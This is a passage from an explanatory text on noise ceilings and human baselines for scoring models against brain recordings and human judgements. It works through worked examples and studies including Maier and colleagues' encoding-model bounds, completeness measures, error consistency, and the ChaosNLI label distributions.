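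The new ceiling had to account for the best model's weights, which the researchers had fitted to brain data. Schütt and colleagues explain that the ceiling for a fitted model has to use the same held-out parts of the tables as the model's own test. With a suitable ceiling, the best model fell below the lower bound, but not significantly. Storrs and colleagues concluded that the claim to have fully explained the data "appears overstated", and that the paper's other claims still stood. The lack of a significant gap is weak evidence for the original claim, since a real gap can easily go undetected in a small or noisy dataset.

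### When brains respond differently

Representational similarity analysis gives every participant the same prediction. Many studies instead use encoding models, which predict each voxel's activity directly. The researcher fits a separate set of weights to the model's internal responses for each participant, so the predictions can differ between participants. Maier and colleagues show that this changes what the upper and lower bounds mean.

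The analysis treats each recording as a mixture of underlying signals plus noise. In its homogeneous case, every recording contains the same mixture. Repeated scans of one person under the same conditions come close to this. In the heterogeneous case, the mixture varies, as it usually does between people, whose brains differ in anatomy and organisation. It can also vary within one person, for example because a picture is familiar by the second viewing.

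In the homogeneous case, the bounds behave much as Nili and colleagues describe. As the number of recordings grows, a recording's correlation with the average of the others rises toward the true ceiling. Its correlation with the average of all recordings falls toward the ceiling, unless that recording is much less noisy than the rest.

When viewers' brains respond differently, both bounds can converge to values below the true ceiling. Suppose a certain voxel responds only to the faces in a film in half the viewers and only to the speech in the other half, and these two signals are uncorrelated. The average across all viewers is an equal blend of the two signals, which correlates at only 0.71 with either one. If the true ceiling for one viewer is 0.8, both estimates will approach 0.8 × 0.71, or 0.57, as more viewers are added. An encoding model with weights fitted to each viewer could reach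 0.8, far above the supposed upper bound.

Real differences are probably milder than this, but they can still make the upper bound wrong. In simulations that Maier and colleagues designed to resemble recordings of people watching television, the supposed upper bound fell below the true ceiling with about eight recordings. They advise against using it when the recordings come from different people. Representational similarity analysis doesn't have this problem, because a model that makes one prediction for everybody can't benefit from individual mixtures.

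Another way to estimate the ceiling for individuals is to predict each person's recording from the other people's, using weights fitted to that person. In the film example, if a viewer's voxel follows faces, the weights can favour other viewers' voxels that also follow faces. With enough data, this method could reach the true ceiling even when people differ. In practice, there are often too many weights to fit. One dataset that Maier and colleagues used has 16 people watching a 48-minute episode of *Sherlock*. Predicting one viewer from 296 voxels in the primary visual cortex of each of the other 15 means fitting 4,440 weights to at most 1,976 moments in time.

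Researchers often repeat this calculation with different numbers of people and extend the resulting curve to an infinitely large group. Maier and colleagues find that the usual curve also gives too low a ceiling, because it levels off too early and doesn't account for the errors from fitting so many weights. They suggest this may be why studies using the method frequently report models scoring above the ceiling.

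When the target is the average of several recordings, researchers can use the split-half method or subtract the noise variance from the variance of the averages, as in the calculation of intraclass correlation. The two methods gave nearly the same answers on real brain data. Both are accurate for long, homogeneous recordings but come out too low for heterogeneous ones, as the split-half method does for raters in camps. Maier and colleagues' recommendations are:

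| What the model predicts | Same mixture in every recording | Different mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| Average of several recordings | Variance method, accurate with enough stimuli | Variance method, as a lower bound |
| One recording at a time | Correlation with the average of the others as a lower bound, and with the average of all as an upper bound | The highest of the leave-one-out estimates, as a lower bound |

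They prefer the variance method to splitting partly because an odd number of recordings can't form two equal halves. When choosing the highest of several estimates, researchers should make the choice on separate data, or they will tend to pick one that is high by chance.

It is uncertain how much these problems affect real studies. Maier and colleagues could check the estimates against a known ceiling only in simulations, and they note that very different true ceilings could produce the same curves as the real recordings. The true ceiling for averages of heterogeneous recordings could in principle be anywhere between the variance estimate and 1.

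### Models that change from one training run to the next

Training the same neural network twice from different random starting weights can produce noticeably different internal responses, even though each finished network normally gives the same response whenever it receives the same picture. Chen and Bonner (2024), in *Accounting for the reliability of deep neural networks in representational modeling*, treat the agreement between such runs as the model's reliability and combine it with the reliability of the brain data through the correction for attenuation, which lowers the ceiling.

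A score well below this ceiling means that the model and the brain differ in ways that unreliability can't explain. A score at the ceiling may mean that the model is right, or that its faults can't be detected through the noise. Chen and Bonner applied the method to image-recognition networks and brain scans, after splitting the responses into components ranked by importance. The similarity between networks and brains fell quickly for the less important components, although many of these were still reliable in both. This suggests that the networks consistently learn some features that differ from those in the brain.

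Chen and Bonner (2024), in *How to estimate noise ceilings for computational models of visual cortex*, propose a combined ceiling that covers variation between repeated recordings, people and training runs. This ceiling suits claims about a method of building and training networks, because the peculiarities of one run don't matter to such claims. However, it is too lenient for judging a single network.

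### From brain recordings to human judgements

The upper and lower bounds work equally well with behavioural data. A table of dissimilarities can come from people's judgements of how different two things are, from how often people confuse them, or from how long people take to tell them apart. The bounds also apply to ordinary ratings, with each person's list of ratings in place of a table. Guo and colleagues' study of faces used the same kind of score.

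For behaviour, the lower bound is easily confused with the human baseline because both can come from correlating one person with the average of the others. The meaning of that correlation depends on what the model is predicting. In Uehara's archive of speech ratings, the typical rater's correlation of 0.62 is only a human baseline if the model predicts the consensus. If it predicts individual raters, about 0.6 is close to the best correlation a single set of predictions can achieve. Uehara's automated scorer correlated at 0.818 with the consensus, but the same predictions would correlate at only about 0.50 with individual raters, which is below the typical rater's 0.62.

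The larger change is that people's judgements differ partly because of real differences of opinion, as well as noise, whereas much of the variation in brain scans comes from the scanner, head movements and activity unrelated to the stimulus. For example, people can disagree about how similar a whale, a shark and a cow are without any measurement error. Some will put the whale with the cow because both are mammals, and others will put it with the shark because both live in the sea.

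Suppose half of a large group judges animals by their biology and half by where they live. Everyone is perfectly consistent, and the tables of the two halves correlate at 0.2. The best single table is the average of the two, which correlates at 0.77 with each person's. With enough people, the upper and lower bounds both approach 0.77, although the data contain no noise. A model at this ceiling falls short of 1 because it misses the disagreement between the two groups, rather than because of noise. A model that was given each person's group could score 1.

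Maier and colleagues note that if a brain-like model is meant to capture what brains have in common, only the signals shared by most people should count, and the true ceiling is lower. A ceiling for judgements is also lower when it is based on shared views than when it includes each person's own.

Finding the higher ceiling requires repeated answers from the same people. One of the brain datasets that Maier and colleagues analysed contains 80 presentations of each picture to the same participant, which is enough to average away most of the noise. If someone were asked 80 times how similar a whale is to a shark, their answers would mostly reflect memory and loss of patience, but even a single repeat is useful. If two people's tables correlate at 0.36 on average, a model that gives everyone the same prediction can reach a correlation of about √0.36, or 0.60. If the same person's tables from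 two different days correlate at 0.64, a model of that person can reach about 0.80. The gap comes from lasting differences in judgement between people, provided that they aren't just remembering their earlier answers.

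## Limits on matching single choices and errors

Many studies ask people to pick one answer from a list instead of giving a rating, then score a model by how often its choice matches a person's. Suppose 60% of a canteen's customers choose soup, 30% choose curry and 10% choose salad. As with the 70/30 item, always predicting the most popular answer reaches the noise ceiling, which is 60% here.

A model does worse if it varies its answers as customers do, predicting soup 60% of the time, curry 30% and salad 10%. It matches a random customer on soup with probability 0.6 × 0.6, on curry with 0.3 × 0.3 and on salad with 0.1 × 0.1, for a total of 46%. That is also the human baseline, so a model can beat it by varying its answers less than people do.

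This advantage can outweigh real mistakes. Over many items with the same shares, a model that gives one fixed answer per item could give the second most popular answer on four items out of ten and still match 48% of responses, more than a perfect imitation of the population would. Whether this is a problem depends on what the model is for. If soup is a restaurant's most popular order, a model that always predicts soup is the better one for guessing the next order, but using it to simulate a hundred customers would overestimate how much soup to prepare.

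### Scoring the model's probabilities

One remedy is to have the model output a probability for each answer and score those probabilities. The usual score is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer the person chose. Reversing the sign gives a loss, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If the model gives soup a probability of 0.6 and salad 0.1, a customer who orders soup adds 0.51 nats to the loss and one who orders salad adds 2.30.

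If *p* is the share of people who choose an answer and *q* is the model's probability for it, the expected loss is:

expected loss = −Σ p ln q

The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true shares, and its value is then the entropy of those shares. For the canteen, the entropy is 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30, or about 0.90 nats. Any other set of probabilities does worse:

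| Probabilities for soup, curry and salad | Agreement when the model gives its likeliest answer | Expected loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 60% | 0.90 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 33% | 1.10 |
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 60% | 1.26 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 60% | infinite |

Three of these models have the same raw agreement but different log-likelihoods. The model that gives soup a 90% probability has a lower log-likelihood than one that gives every dish the same probability.

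The entropy is hard to estimate when each item has few responses. Small samples exaggerate agreement, often by missing the rarer answers, so the estimates are too low on average. With one response per item, the estimate is always zero. With responses from the canteen, it averages 0.53 nats for three responses, 0.78 for ten and 0.88 for fifty. A model that gave exactly the right probabilities would therefore seem to be 0.37 nats short of perfect with three responses per item.

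Predicting each response from the others gives an estimate that is too high instead. If a researcher uses three canteen orders to predict a fourth, adding one to each dish's count so that no dish has a probability of zero, the average loss is 1.02 nats. The true entropy lies between the two averages, but a range of 0.53 to 1.02 is of little use when blind guessing gives a loss of 1.10.

Too few responses also distort the ceiling for raw agreement, in this case by making it too high. Among three orders, the most popular dish accounts for 71% on average, well above the true 60%.

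### Completeness

Even when a researcher knows the best possible score, a raw score can be hard to interpret. As Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) point out in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, 55% accuracy would be striking for predicting whether a share price will rise or fall, but very weak for predicting the movement of a planet. Their solution, which Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2021) develop in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, is to compare a model with both the best possible prediction and a naive one, such as a random guess:

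completeness = (naive error − model's error) / (naive error − lowest possible error)

A model that does no better than the naive prediction has a completeness of 0, and one that makes only unavoidable errors has a completeness of 1. In the canteen example, a model with an expected loss of 1.00 nats would have a completeness of about 0.5, since guessing gives a loss of 1.10 and the lowest possible loss is 0.90.

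Fudenberg and colleagues applied this to people's choices in simple games. Each player picks one of three options, and payoffs depend on both choices. In one game, the first option pays 40, 10 or 70, the second pays 20, 80 or 0, and the third pays 30, 100 or 60. The theory they tested assumes that some people choose at random, others choose whatever pays best against a random opponent, and others reason further. In practice, it predicted that people would choose the option with the highest average payoff, which is the third in this game.

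The data contained 23,137 choices in 486 games. To estimate the lowest possible error, the researchers found the most common choice in each game in one part of the data, and used it to predict the choices in the rest. Random guessing is wrong about two thirds of the time. The results for three overlapping sets of games were:

| Games | Theory's error | Lowest possible error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
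| No option is always worse than another | 0.49 | 0.41 | 68% |
| The theory's reasoning players miss a much larger joint payoff | 0.44 | 0.34 | 68% |
| One option has a much higher average payoff | 0.28 | 0.27 | 97% |

The theory's error was five points lower in the joint-payoff games than in the games where no option is always worse, but its completeness was the same. People agreed with one another more in the joint-payoff games, so better predictions were possible.

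Completeness also excludes the accuracy that random guessing would achieve. In the games where no option is always worse, the theory was right 51% of the time and the best possible prediction was right 59% of the time. Dividing the first by the second gives 86%, but random guessing would get 56% on the same scale.

Estimating the lowest possible error this way requires many responses to each item. The games had about 50 responses each, and the estimate hardly changed when the researchers used only 70% of the data. Most datasets of human labels have far fewer responses per item.

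The lowest possible error also depends on the information available to the model. In another application, 179 students looked at 50 lotteries and stated the smallest certain payment they would accept instead of each one. Cumulative prospect theory, a widely used account of how people weigh risks, had a mean squared error of 68.43. Predicting the average payout gave an error of 103.81, and the lowest possible error was 65.58, so the theory was 92% complete. Its remaining errors were large because people valued the same lottery differently. If researchers also knew how each student had valued other lotteries, they could make better predictions, and prospect theory would be less complete even though its own predictions had not changed.

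A high completeness doesn't always mean that a theory has captured something specific about people, because a sufficiently flexible theory can fit any data. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore reports completeness alongside restrictiveness, which is low for theories that also fit made-up data well. Completeness also scores only the best-fitting version of a theory. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes taking a weighted average of the error over all the versions a theory allows. This lowers the score of a theory that would have fit very different behaviour equally well.

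### Treating disagreement as error

When items have only a few responses each, researchers sometimes assume that every item has one true answer and that people who disagree with it are mistaken. Qu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) use this approach in *TripScore*, a test of AI travel planning. They asked 203 travel experts to compare 1,468 pairs of itineraries. Three experts judged each pair, choosing the first plan, the second plan or neither. On average, two experts agreed 71.7% of the time, while the automated scorer agreed with the experts' verdicts 60.3% of the time.

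The correction assumes that every expert gives the true answer with the same probability, *r*, and otherwise picks one of the wrong answers at random. This is called symmetric noise, because every wrong answer is equally likely. Two experts agree if both are right or if both make the same mistake. With *K* possible answers:

agreement between two experts = r² + (1 − r)² / (K − 1)

For three answers and 71.7% agreement, *r* is 83.9%. If the scorer gives the true answer with probability *m*, its agreement with an expert is:

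agreement with an expert = m r + (1 − m)(1 − r) / (K − 1)

Setting this to 60.3% gives 68.9% for *m*. Qu and colleagues divide 68.9% by 83.9% and report that the scorer reaches about 82% of the "human reliability ceiling". But 83.9% is a human baseline, not a ceiling, because under these assumptions it is how often a single expert is right, and a perfect scorer would be right every time.

The calculation also treats the 60.3% as agreement with individual experts, although the researchers measured it against the majority of three, after dropping pairs without a clear winner. If each expert were right 83.9% of the time, their majority would be right about 96% of the time, and the corrected figure would be about 62%, barely above the raw one. Random guessing would score 50%, so the scorer achieves only a little over a fifth of the possible improvement over chance. That is much lower than 82%,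 although both figures come from the same data and the same assumptions about noise.

A deeper problem is that experts may disagree because they want different things. Suppose 70% of experts prefer relaxed holidays, 30% prefer busy ones, and every pair contains one of each. Nobody makes a mistake, and two experts agree 58% of the time. With two possible answers, the formula gives an *r* of 70%, which means counting the experts who prefer busy holidays as wrong on every pair. A scorer that always picks the relaxed plan agrees with 70% of experts, and the correction raises this to 100%, even though the scorer never picks the plan that 30% of experts prefer.

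The correction can also go wrong when some items are harder than others. If everyone agrees on half the items and people split evenly between two answers on the rest, no model can match more than 75% of responses. Two people also agree 75% of the time, and the formula converts that agreement rate into a limit of 85%. This ceiling is too high, so even the best possible model appears to make errors.

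Qu and colleagues checked their assumptions by predicting how often all three experts would agree. They predicted 59.4% and observed 59.0%. This match is only weak support for the assumptions, because it follows almost entirely from the 71.7% agreement between pairs. At that level of pairwise agreement, three experts must be unanimous at least 57.5% of the time, whatever the reason for their disagreements. The figure can be higher only if the three experts sometimes give three different answers. The check therefore can't distinguish mistakes from differences in taste.

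### Whether a model and a person make the same errors

Some tasks do have correct answers, such as naming the animal in a photograph. A model and a person may then agree simply because both are usually right. Error consistency measures whether they tend to be wrong on the same items, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. The researcher marks every response as right or wrong, then calculates Cohen's kappa:

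κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here, two observers agree on an item if both are right or both are wrong, so they agree even if one calls a bear a dog and the other calls it a cat.

Suppose a person and a model each recognise 80 of 100 animals. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right on about 64 and both wrong on about 4, for an expected agreement of 68%. If they are instead both right on 72 and both wrong on 12, their observed agreement is 84%, and kappa is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) shows that when two observers are equally accurate, kappa can be read as a rate of copying. Kappa would be 0.5 if the model copied the person's result on half the animals and was right or wrong independently on the others.

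This interpretation doesn't hold when accuracies differ. If the person is right 70% of the time and the model 95%, kappa can't exceed 0.22, even if the model misidentifies only animals that the person also gets wrong. If the model never makes a mistake, kappa is zero however accurate the person is. A model can therefore have low error consistency simply because it is better at the task.

Chance also has a large effect on measured agreement. Klein and colleagues simulated pairs of observers with a true kappa of 0.5 and found that the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials. That width is roughly the size of the gap between people and machines in an experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, in which people and 52 neural networks sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories. Geirhos and colleagues did not report confidence intervals.

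Klein and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in every score by repeatedly resampling the trials and recalculating the scores. The main finding held, as people's errors still overlapped more with one another's than with the models'. Part of this difference may arise because people were closer in accuracy to one another than to many of the models, and similar accuracy allows a higher kappa.

Rankings of the models were less certain. No model's interval was clearly separate from its neighbours'. Still, about 94% of pairs of models kept their order in a typical resample, so the experiment can distinguish strong models from weak ones, but not models ranked next to each other. On Brain-Score, a public ranking of how closely neural networks resemble the brain and human behaviour, the same model stayed in first place, but any of the top ten could have been second. Klein and colleagues had to estimate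 these intervals without the models' individual responses, which Brain-Score doesn't keep.

They recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer, with accuracy around 75% and no higher than 90%. Kappa is unstable when observers make few errors, and estimates from small samples of very accurate observers tend to be too low.

### Recognising objects from their outlines

*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) illustrates both the appeal of error consistency and the difficulty of setting a ceiling for it. The study tested 45 vision models on several tasks based on Gestalt psychology, the study of how people organise what they see into wholes. In one task, the models sorted 80 black silhouettes of objects into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and clock. Ten people had done the same task in an earlier experiment.

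 The people were right 71.9% of the time, and 34 of the models did better.

The study uses the average kappa between two people, 0.489, as its ceiling. Of the 34 models that were more accurate than people, 30 fell below this value. The other four reached or passed it, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest at 0.589.

Higher accuracy did not reliably bring a higher kappa. SigLIP, a network trained to match images with text, was right on 83.8% of silhouettes and had a kappa of 0.365. CLIP, a similar network, was right on 75.0% and had a kappa of 0.453. A model with SigLIP's accuracy could still reach a kappa of about 0.66 with a person of average accuracy, so its higher accuracy doesn't explain its low kappa.

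The 0.489 is a human baseline, not a noise ceiling, so a model can exceed it. Suppose 90% of people recognise each of 75 easy silhouettes, and 20% recognise each of 25 hard ones. If their errors are otherwise independent, two people have an average kappa of 0.46. A model that gets every easy silhouette right and every hard one wrong has an average kappa of 0.68 with these people. Like the model that always predicts soup, it scores higher than a typical person because it makes no errors particular to one person.

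Athreya and Malladi considered whether a model might match the average of ten people more easily than one person matches another. They compared each person with the average of the other nine and got 0.487, almost the same as the value for one person against another. But each person in that comparison still has lapses, so 0.487 is another human baseline rather than a ceiling. The most typical person reached 0.616, higher than any model, and the true ceiling could be higher still.

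The study also used only 80 silhouettes, far fewer than the 1,000 trials that Klein and colleagues recommend. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 includes 0.489, the average for pairs of people, so its lead over them may be due to chance. The order of the top four models is even less certain. The evidence that accuracy and error consistency diverge is stronger because it comes from the pattern across all 45 models.

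Since kappa ignores which wrong answer an observer gives, the study also counted how often each model gave the most common human answer. Claude Opus 4.6 did so on 65 of the 80 silhouettes but identified only 62 correctly, so on at least three silhouettes it gave the most common human answer when that answer was wrong.

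## Datasets with many human labels per item

Three or five labels per item are too few to show how a population's answers are split. A few research groups have therefore collected dozens of labels for every item, which lets researchers score a model against the whole label distribution. The best-known of these datasets is ChaosNLI, which has 100 new labels for each of 4,645 items (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020, *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*).

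The items come from three older datasets. In SNLI and MNLI, annotators read a context and decide whether a statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. In αNLI, they read the beginning and end of a short story and choose which of two events better explains what happened in between. For example, Jenny leaves a window ajar and comes home to a mess, and annotators choose between a thief climbing in and her husband coming home and closing the window.

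| Part of ChaosNLI | Items | Possible answers | Which items | Majority label changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| αNLI | 1,532 | 2 | The whole development set | 10.6% |
| SNLI | 1,514 | 3 | Those with a 3–2 split among five earlier labels | 25.0% |
| MNLI | 1,599 | 3 | Those with a 3–2 split among five earlier labels | 31.8% |

The last column gives the share of items where the most common of the 100 new labels differed from the original label. These rates are high partly because Nie and colleagues picked SNLI and MNLI items that people had already disagreed on. The changed labels make up 3.8% of the full SNLI development set and 5.1% of the full MNLI development set, which have about 10,000 items each.

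The original labels could be wrong this often even if every annotator was careful. Suppose 60% of people would say that a statement follows from its context and 40% would say "neither". When five people split 3–2 on this item, the majority chooses "neither" 40% of the time.

People disagree a little even on items where all five original annotators agreed. In a pilot study, Nie and colleagues collected 50 labels for each of 100 such items from SNLI. The average entropy of an item's labels was about that of a 94/6 split, compared with a 76/24 split for the SNLI items in ChaosNLI.

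### Screening people when there is no right answer

Nie and colleagues tested their annotators on separate, easy items to find careless ones. To choose these items, they collected 50 labels for each candidate and kept the items on which more than 95% of people agreed. They used a separate test because the common method, checking who disagrees with the rest, doesn't work on items that divide careful people too.

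Annotators had to get five of these easy items right before they could start. They then practised on 10 to 12 more, with corrections, and had to get at least 75% right. After that, about one item in ten was a hidden test. Anyone who fell below 75% on the hidden tests, or got four in a row wrong, could not continue. For SNLI and MNLI, 39.9% of people failed the entry test and the later checks removed 14.1%. For αNLI, the figures were 7.4% and 1.3%. The annotators' average accuracy on the easy items settled at about 92%.

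Many of the remaining disagreements are easy to understand. In one SNLI item, a person glides under a huge parachute at sunrise, and the statement is that the person is using it to fall to safety. Fifty people said that this was definitely correct and 50 said "neither". Parachutes bring people down safely, but this person may be gliding for fun.

Another item describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the statement is that she is listening to music. Three of the five original annotators judged this definitely correct, but 93 of the 100 new ones chose "neither", presumably because she could be listening to a podcast or to nothing at all.

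### Measuring the distance between two distributions

The log-likelihood from the canteen example could be used to score a model on these items, but a single zero probability can make the loss infinite. Nie and colleagues mainly used the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical and always stays finite. To compute it, take the average *m* of the human shares *p* and the model's probabilities *q*, then measure how far each is from that average:

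distance = √(½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m))

If people split 50/50 on an item and the model predicts 90/10, the average is 70/30. The two sums are 0.087 and 0.116, half their total is 0.102, and the distance is 0.32. These are the distances between a 50/50 split and some other predictions:

| Model's prediction | Distance from 50/50 |
|---|---|
| 56/44 | 0.04 |
| 73/27 | 0.17 |
| 88/12 | 0.30 |
| 100/0 | 0.46 |

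The largest possible distance is 0.83 with natural logarithms and 1 with base-2 logarithms, which make every distance about 20% larger. Some papers also leave out the square root and report a divergence instead of a distance. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) reports an average base-2 divergence of 0.299 between human emotion labels and the predictions of RoBERTa, a language model trained for the task. That corresponds to an average distance of at most 0.46 in the table's units.

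### How far apart two crowds should be

To estimate how well people would score, Nie and colleagues had new annotators provide 100 more labels per item for 200 items from each part of ChaosNLI. The average distance between the original and new label distributions was 0.042 for αNLI, 0.061 for SNLI and 0.070 for MNLI.

Chance alone would produce nearly the same distances. If a population splits 50/50 on an item, two random samples of 100 people will differ by 5.6 percentage points on average, a distance of about 0.04.

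The calculation also works for other splits and for more than two answers. When two distributions are close, the squared distance is approximately:

distance² ≈ ⅛ Σ d²/m

Here *d* is the difference between the two shares of one answer. If both samples contain *n* labels from the same population, the sum behaves like 2/*n* times a chi-squared variable, which is a sum of squared random numbers from a standard normal distribution. There is one such number for two possible answers and two for three. Therefore:

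distance ≈ √(chi-squared) / (2√n)

The square root of the chi-squared variable averages 0.80 with two possible answers and 1.25 with three. With 100 labels per sample, the divisor is 20, so the expected distance is 0.040 for two answers and 0.063 for three. The population's split doesn't appear in the formula, so a 50/50 item and an 80/20 item have the same expected distance. The split does matter when one answer is rare. With two possible answers, the expected distance is about 0.043 if 2% of people choose the rarer one, but 0.024 if 0.3% do.

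The distances for αNLI and SNLI are within the range expected by chance. The MNLI distance is about 0.007 higher, roughly three times the standard error for 200 items, so the two crowds may have differed slightly, or rare answers may have raised the distance. Either way, the lower figure for αNLI doesn't show that people agree more about stories, since most of the gap comes from having two possible answers instead of three.

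Zhou, Nie and Bansal (2021), in *Distributed NLI*, call the distance between the crowds an "estimated human upper-bound", but a perfect model could beat it. A second crowd has sampling noise of its own, whereas a perfect model knows the population's exact shares, so only the first crowd's noise separates the two. This makes the expected distance smaller by a factor of √2:

| Labels per item | Two crowds, two answers | Two crowds, three answers | Perfect model, two answers | Perfect model, three answers |
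|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.063 | 0.028 | 0.044 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.014 |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.004 |

The right-hand columns give the noise ceiling for this score, which is a floor here because lower distances are better. The two-crowd columns give a human baseline for a whole crowd. Both depend mainly on the number of labels collected and approach zero as that number grows. The minimum error in predicting one person's answer doesn't shrink with more labels. On a 50/50 item, a model that doesn't know who is answering will be wrong half the time, whether the dataset has 100 labels or 10,000.

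Even with 100 labels per item, the most common answer can be uncertain. The second crowd's most common answer matched the first crowd's on 97% of αNLI items, 94% of SNLI items and 86% of MNLI items. If a population splits 51/49, most people in a sample of 100 will choose the less popular answer about 38% of the time.

### What models have achieved on ChaosNLI

In 2020, Nie and colleagues trained several language models, including BERT and RoBERTa, on ordinary single labels and tested them. On the MNLI items, a guess that gives every answer the same probability came closer to the human distribution than any of the models did. RoBERTa-large, the most accurate model, matched the crowd's majority label on 64% of MNLI items, but it was farther from the human distribution than that guess, at a distance of 0.311. The models' accuracy fell from about 90% on the items with the most human agreement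 to about 50% on those with the least.

These are the average distances from that study and two later ones:

| Predictions | αNLI | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 0.321 | 0.383 | 0.302 |
| Best models in 2020 (Nie and colleagues) | 0.213 | 0.220 | 0.306 |
| Best method with label distributions, 2021 (Zhou and colleagues) | 0.159 | 0.181 | 0.197 |
| Language model without extra training, 2026 (Wu, Wang and colleagues) | – | 0.375 | 0.376 |
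| Same model trained on majority labels | – | 0.445 | 0.510 |
| Same model trained on label distributions | – | 0.191 | 0.173 |
| Second crowd of 100 people | 0.042 | 0.061 | 0.070 |
| Perfect model, by calculation | 0.028 | 0.044 | 0.044 |

Much of the early improvement came from making models less confident. Zhou and colleagues divided a model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities, which spreads the probabilities more evenly without changing which answer is most probable. They chose the constant using 100 items with full label distributions, and ten items worked almost as well. For the results in the table, they relabelled a large training set with the adjusted model's probabilities and trained a new model on it.

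In *SHALA-LLM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a general language model, write a probability for each label. They trained it by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer its probabilities were to the human shares, and gave more weight to items with more human disagreement. Across the SNLI and MNLI items together, the average distance between the model's probabilities and the human shares fell from 0.375 to 0.181. Without the extra weighting it fell to 0.192, so most of the gain came from training on the label distributions.

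When Wu and colleagues instead rewarded the model for favouring the majority label, it picked the most popular answer more often (accuracy rose from 60% to 70%) but was worse at showing how many people disagreed with that answer (distance worsened from 0.375 to 0.477).

Small differences between studies in the table may not mean much. Wu and colleagues warn that the models and experimental settings differ, and the choice of logarithm base can change a distance by 20%. They list a distance of 0.207 for a 2025 method that uses explanations written by language models. Their own result on the SNLI items, 0.191, is slightly worse than the 0.181 that Zhou and colleagues reported in 2021.

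The gap between the trained model and people is much larger than any of these uncertainties. A distance of 0.173 is like predicting 73/27 for an item that splits people 50/50. Removing the sampling noise in the human labels would only lower the distance to about 0.166.

One of Wu and colleagues' examples shows what such errors can look like. In the context, everyone got tired of clever analyses, and economics turned towards collecting data. In the statement, everyone got tired of clever analyses and of collecting data. Of the 100 annotators, 45 said the statement followed from the context, 17 said "neither" and 38 said it contradicted the context. The untrained model gave contradiction a probability of 1, which put its distribution at a distance of 0.54 from the human shares.

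After training, the model gave "contradiction" a probability of 0.30, "neither" 0.50 and "follows" 0.20. The distance fell to 0.26, a clear improvement, but the model now gave the highest probability to the answer that the fewest people chose. Equal probabilities for all three answers would have been closer, at 0.14.

#### Reasoning before answering

Many newer language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this on ChaosNLI by comparing the probabilities that seven openly available models gave to each answer before and after reasoning. On the MNLI items, reasoning made five of the seven models less accurate but brought six of the seven closer to the human distribution.

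The figures reported for MNLI after reasoning, 0.072 to 0.083, are probably divergences, without the square root, so their closeness to the second crowd's distance of 0.070 is misleading. The main text calls them divergences, and the figures from before reasoning are close to the square of the distance for equal probabilities, although a formula in the appendix includes the root. Taking the root gives distances of about 0.27 to 0.29, only slightly better than the 0.302 for equal probabilities.

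The way Chen and colleagues calculated probabilities may explain part of this. They divided each answer's raw score, typically above 10, by the sum of the scores. Scores of 20, 18 and 16 would then become 37%, 33% and 30%. The usual conversion, which exponentiates the scores first, would give 87%, 12% and 2%. Their method can therefore give answers nearly equal probabilities even when the model strongly favours one, so these distances don't show how well the models' ordinary predictions match people.

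The study's main experiment gave each model the reasoning that another had written. On the MNLI items, the source of the reasoning accounted for more than 98% of the variation in accuracy. It accounted for only 9% of the variation in distance from the human distribution, while the model reading the reasoning accounted for 83%. The reasoning largely determined which answer the model rated most probable, perhaps because it usually ended by naming one, but had little effect on how the model divided the remaining probability.

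A check with exponentiated scores gave a similar result, with 77% for the model and 13% for the reasoning. However, the researchers first divided the scores by 10, which also flattens the probabilities.

#### Other evidence from language models

GPT-5 was also further from people than people were from one another in *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025). The study split the human annotators' labels into two groups ten times and found an average divergence of 0.35 between the groups. GPT-5's divergence from people was 0.47, and that of several models combined was 0.39. When the study merged its detailed categories into broader ones, the human figure fell to 0.12 and GPT-5's to 0.25. As with ChaosNLI, the human figure is a baseline, not a ceiling, and depends heavily on the number of categories.

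A model can be uncertain about the items that divide people and still get their answers wrong. If 20% of people say "yes" and a model predicts 80%, it predicts the right amount of disagreement but the wrong majority answer. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) uses this case to argue for two separate scores, one for whether the model is more uncertain on items where people disagree more and one for whether its probabilities match the proportions of people who give each answer.

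Models' uncertainty is also only weakly related to human disagreement, so researchers still need human labels to find out which items divide people. *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez, 2025) compared disagreement in ChaosNLI with several measures of how difficult an item is for models, such as how confident they are and how early in training they get it right. The highest correlation was 0.44 for SNLI and 0.25 for MNLI, and some MNLI correlations were close to zero.

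### Other ways to collect disagreement

ChaosNLI followed a 2019 study by Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski, who collected about 19,840 judgements of whether one sentence supports another. Nie and colleagues say that 50 people judged each item, while Zhou and colleagues say 100. Fifty fits the total better, since Zhou and colleagues used 297 of the items, and 100 judgements of each would make 29,700.

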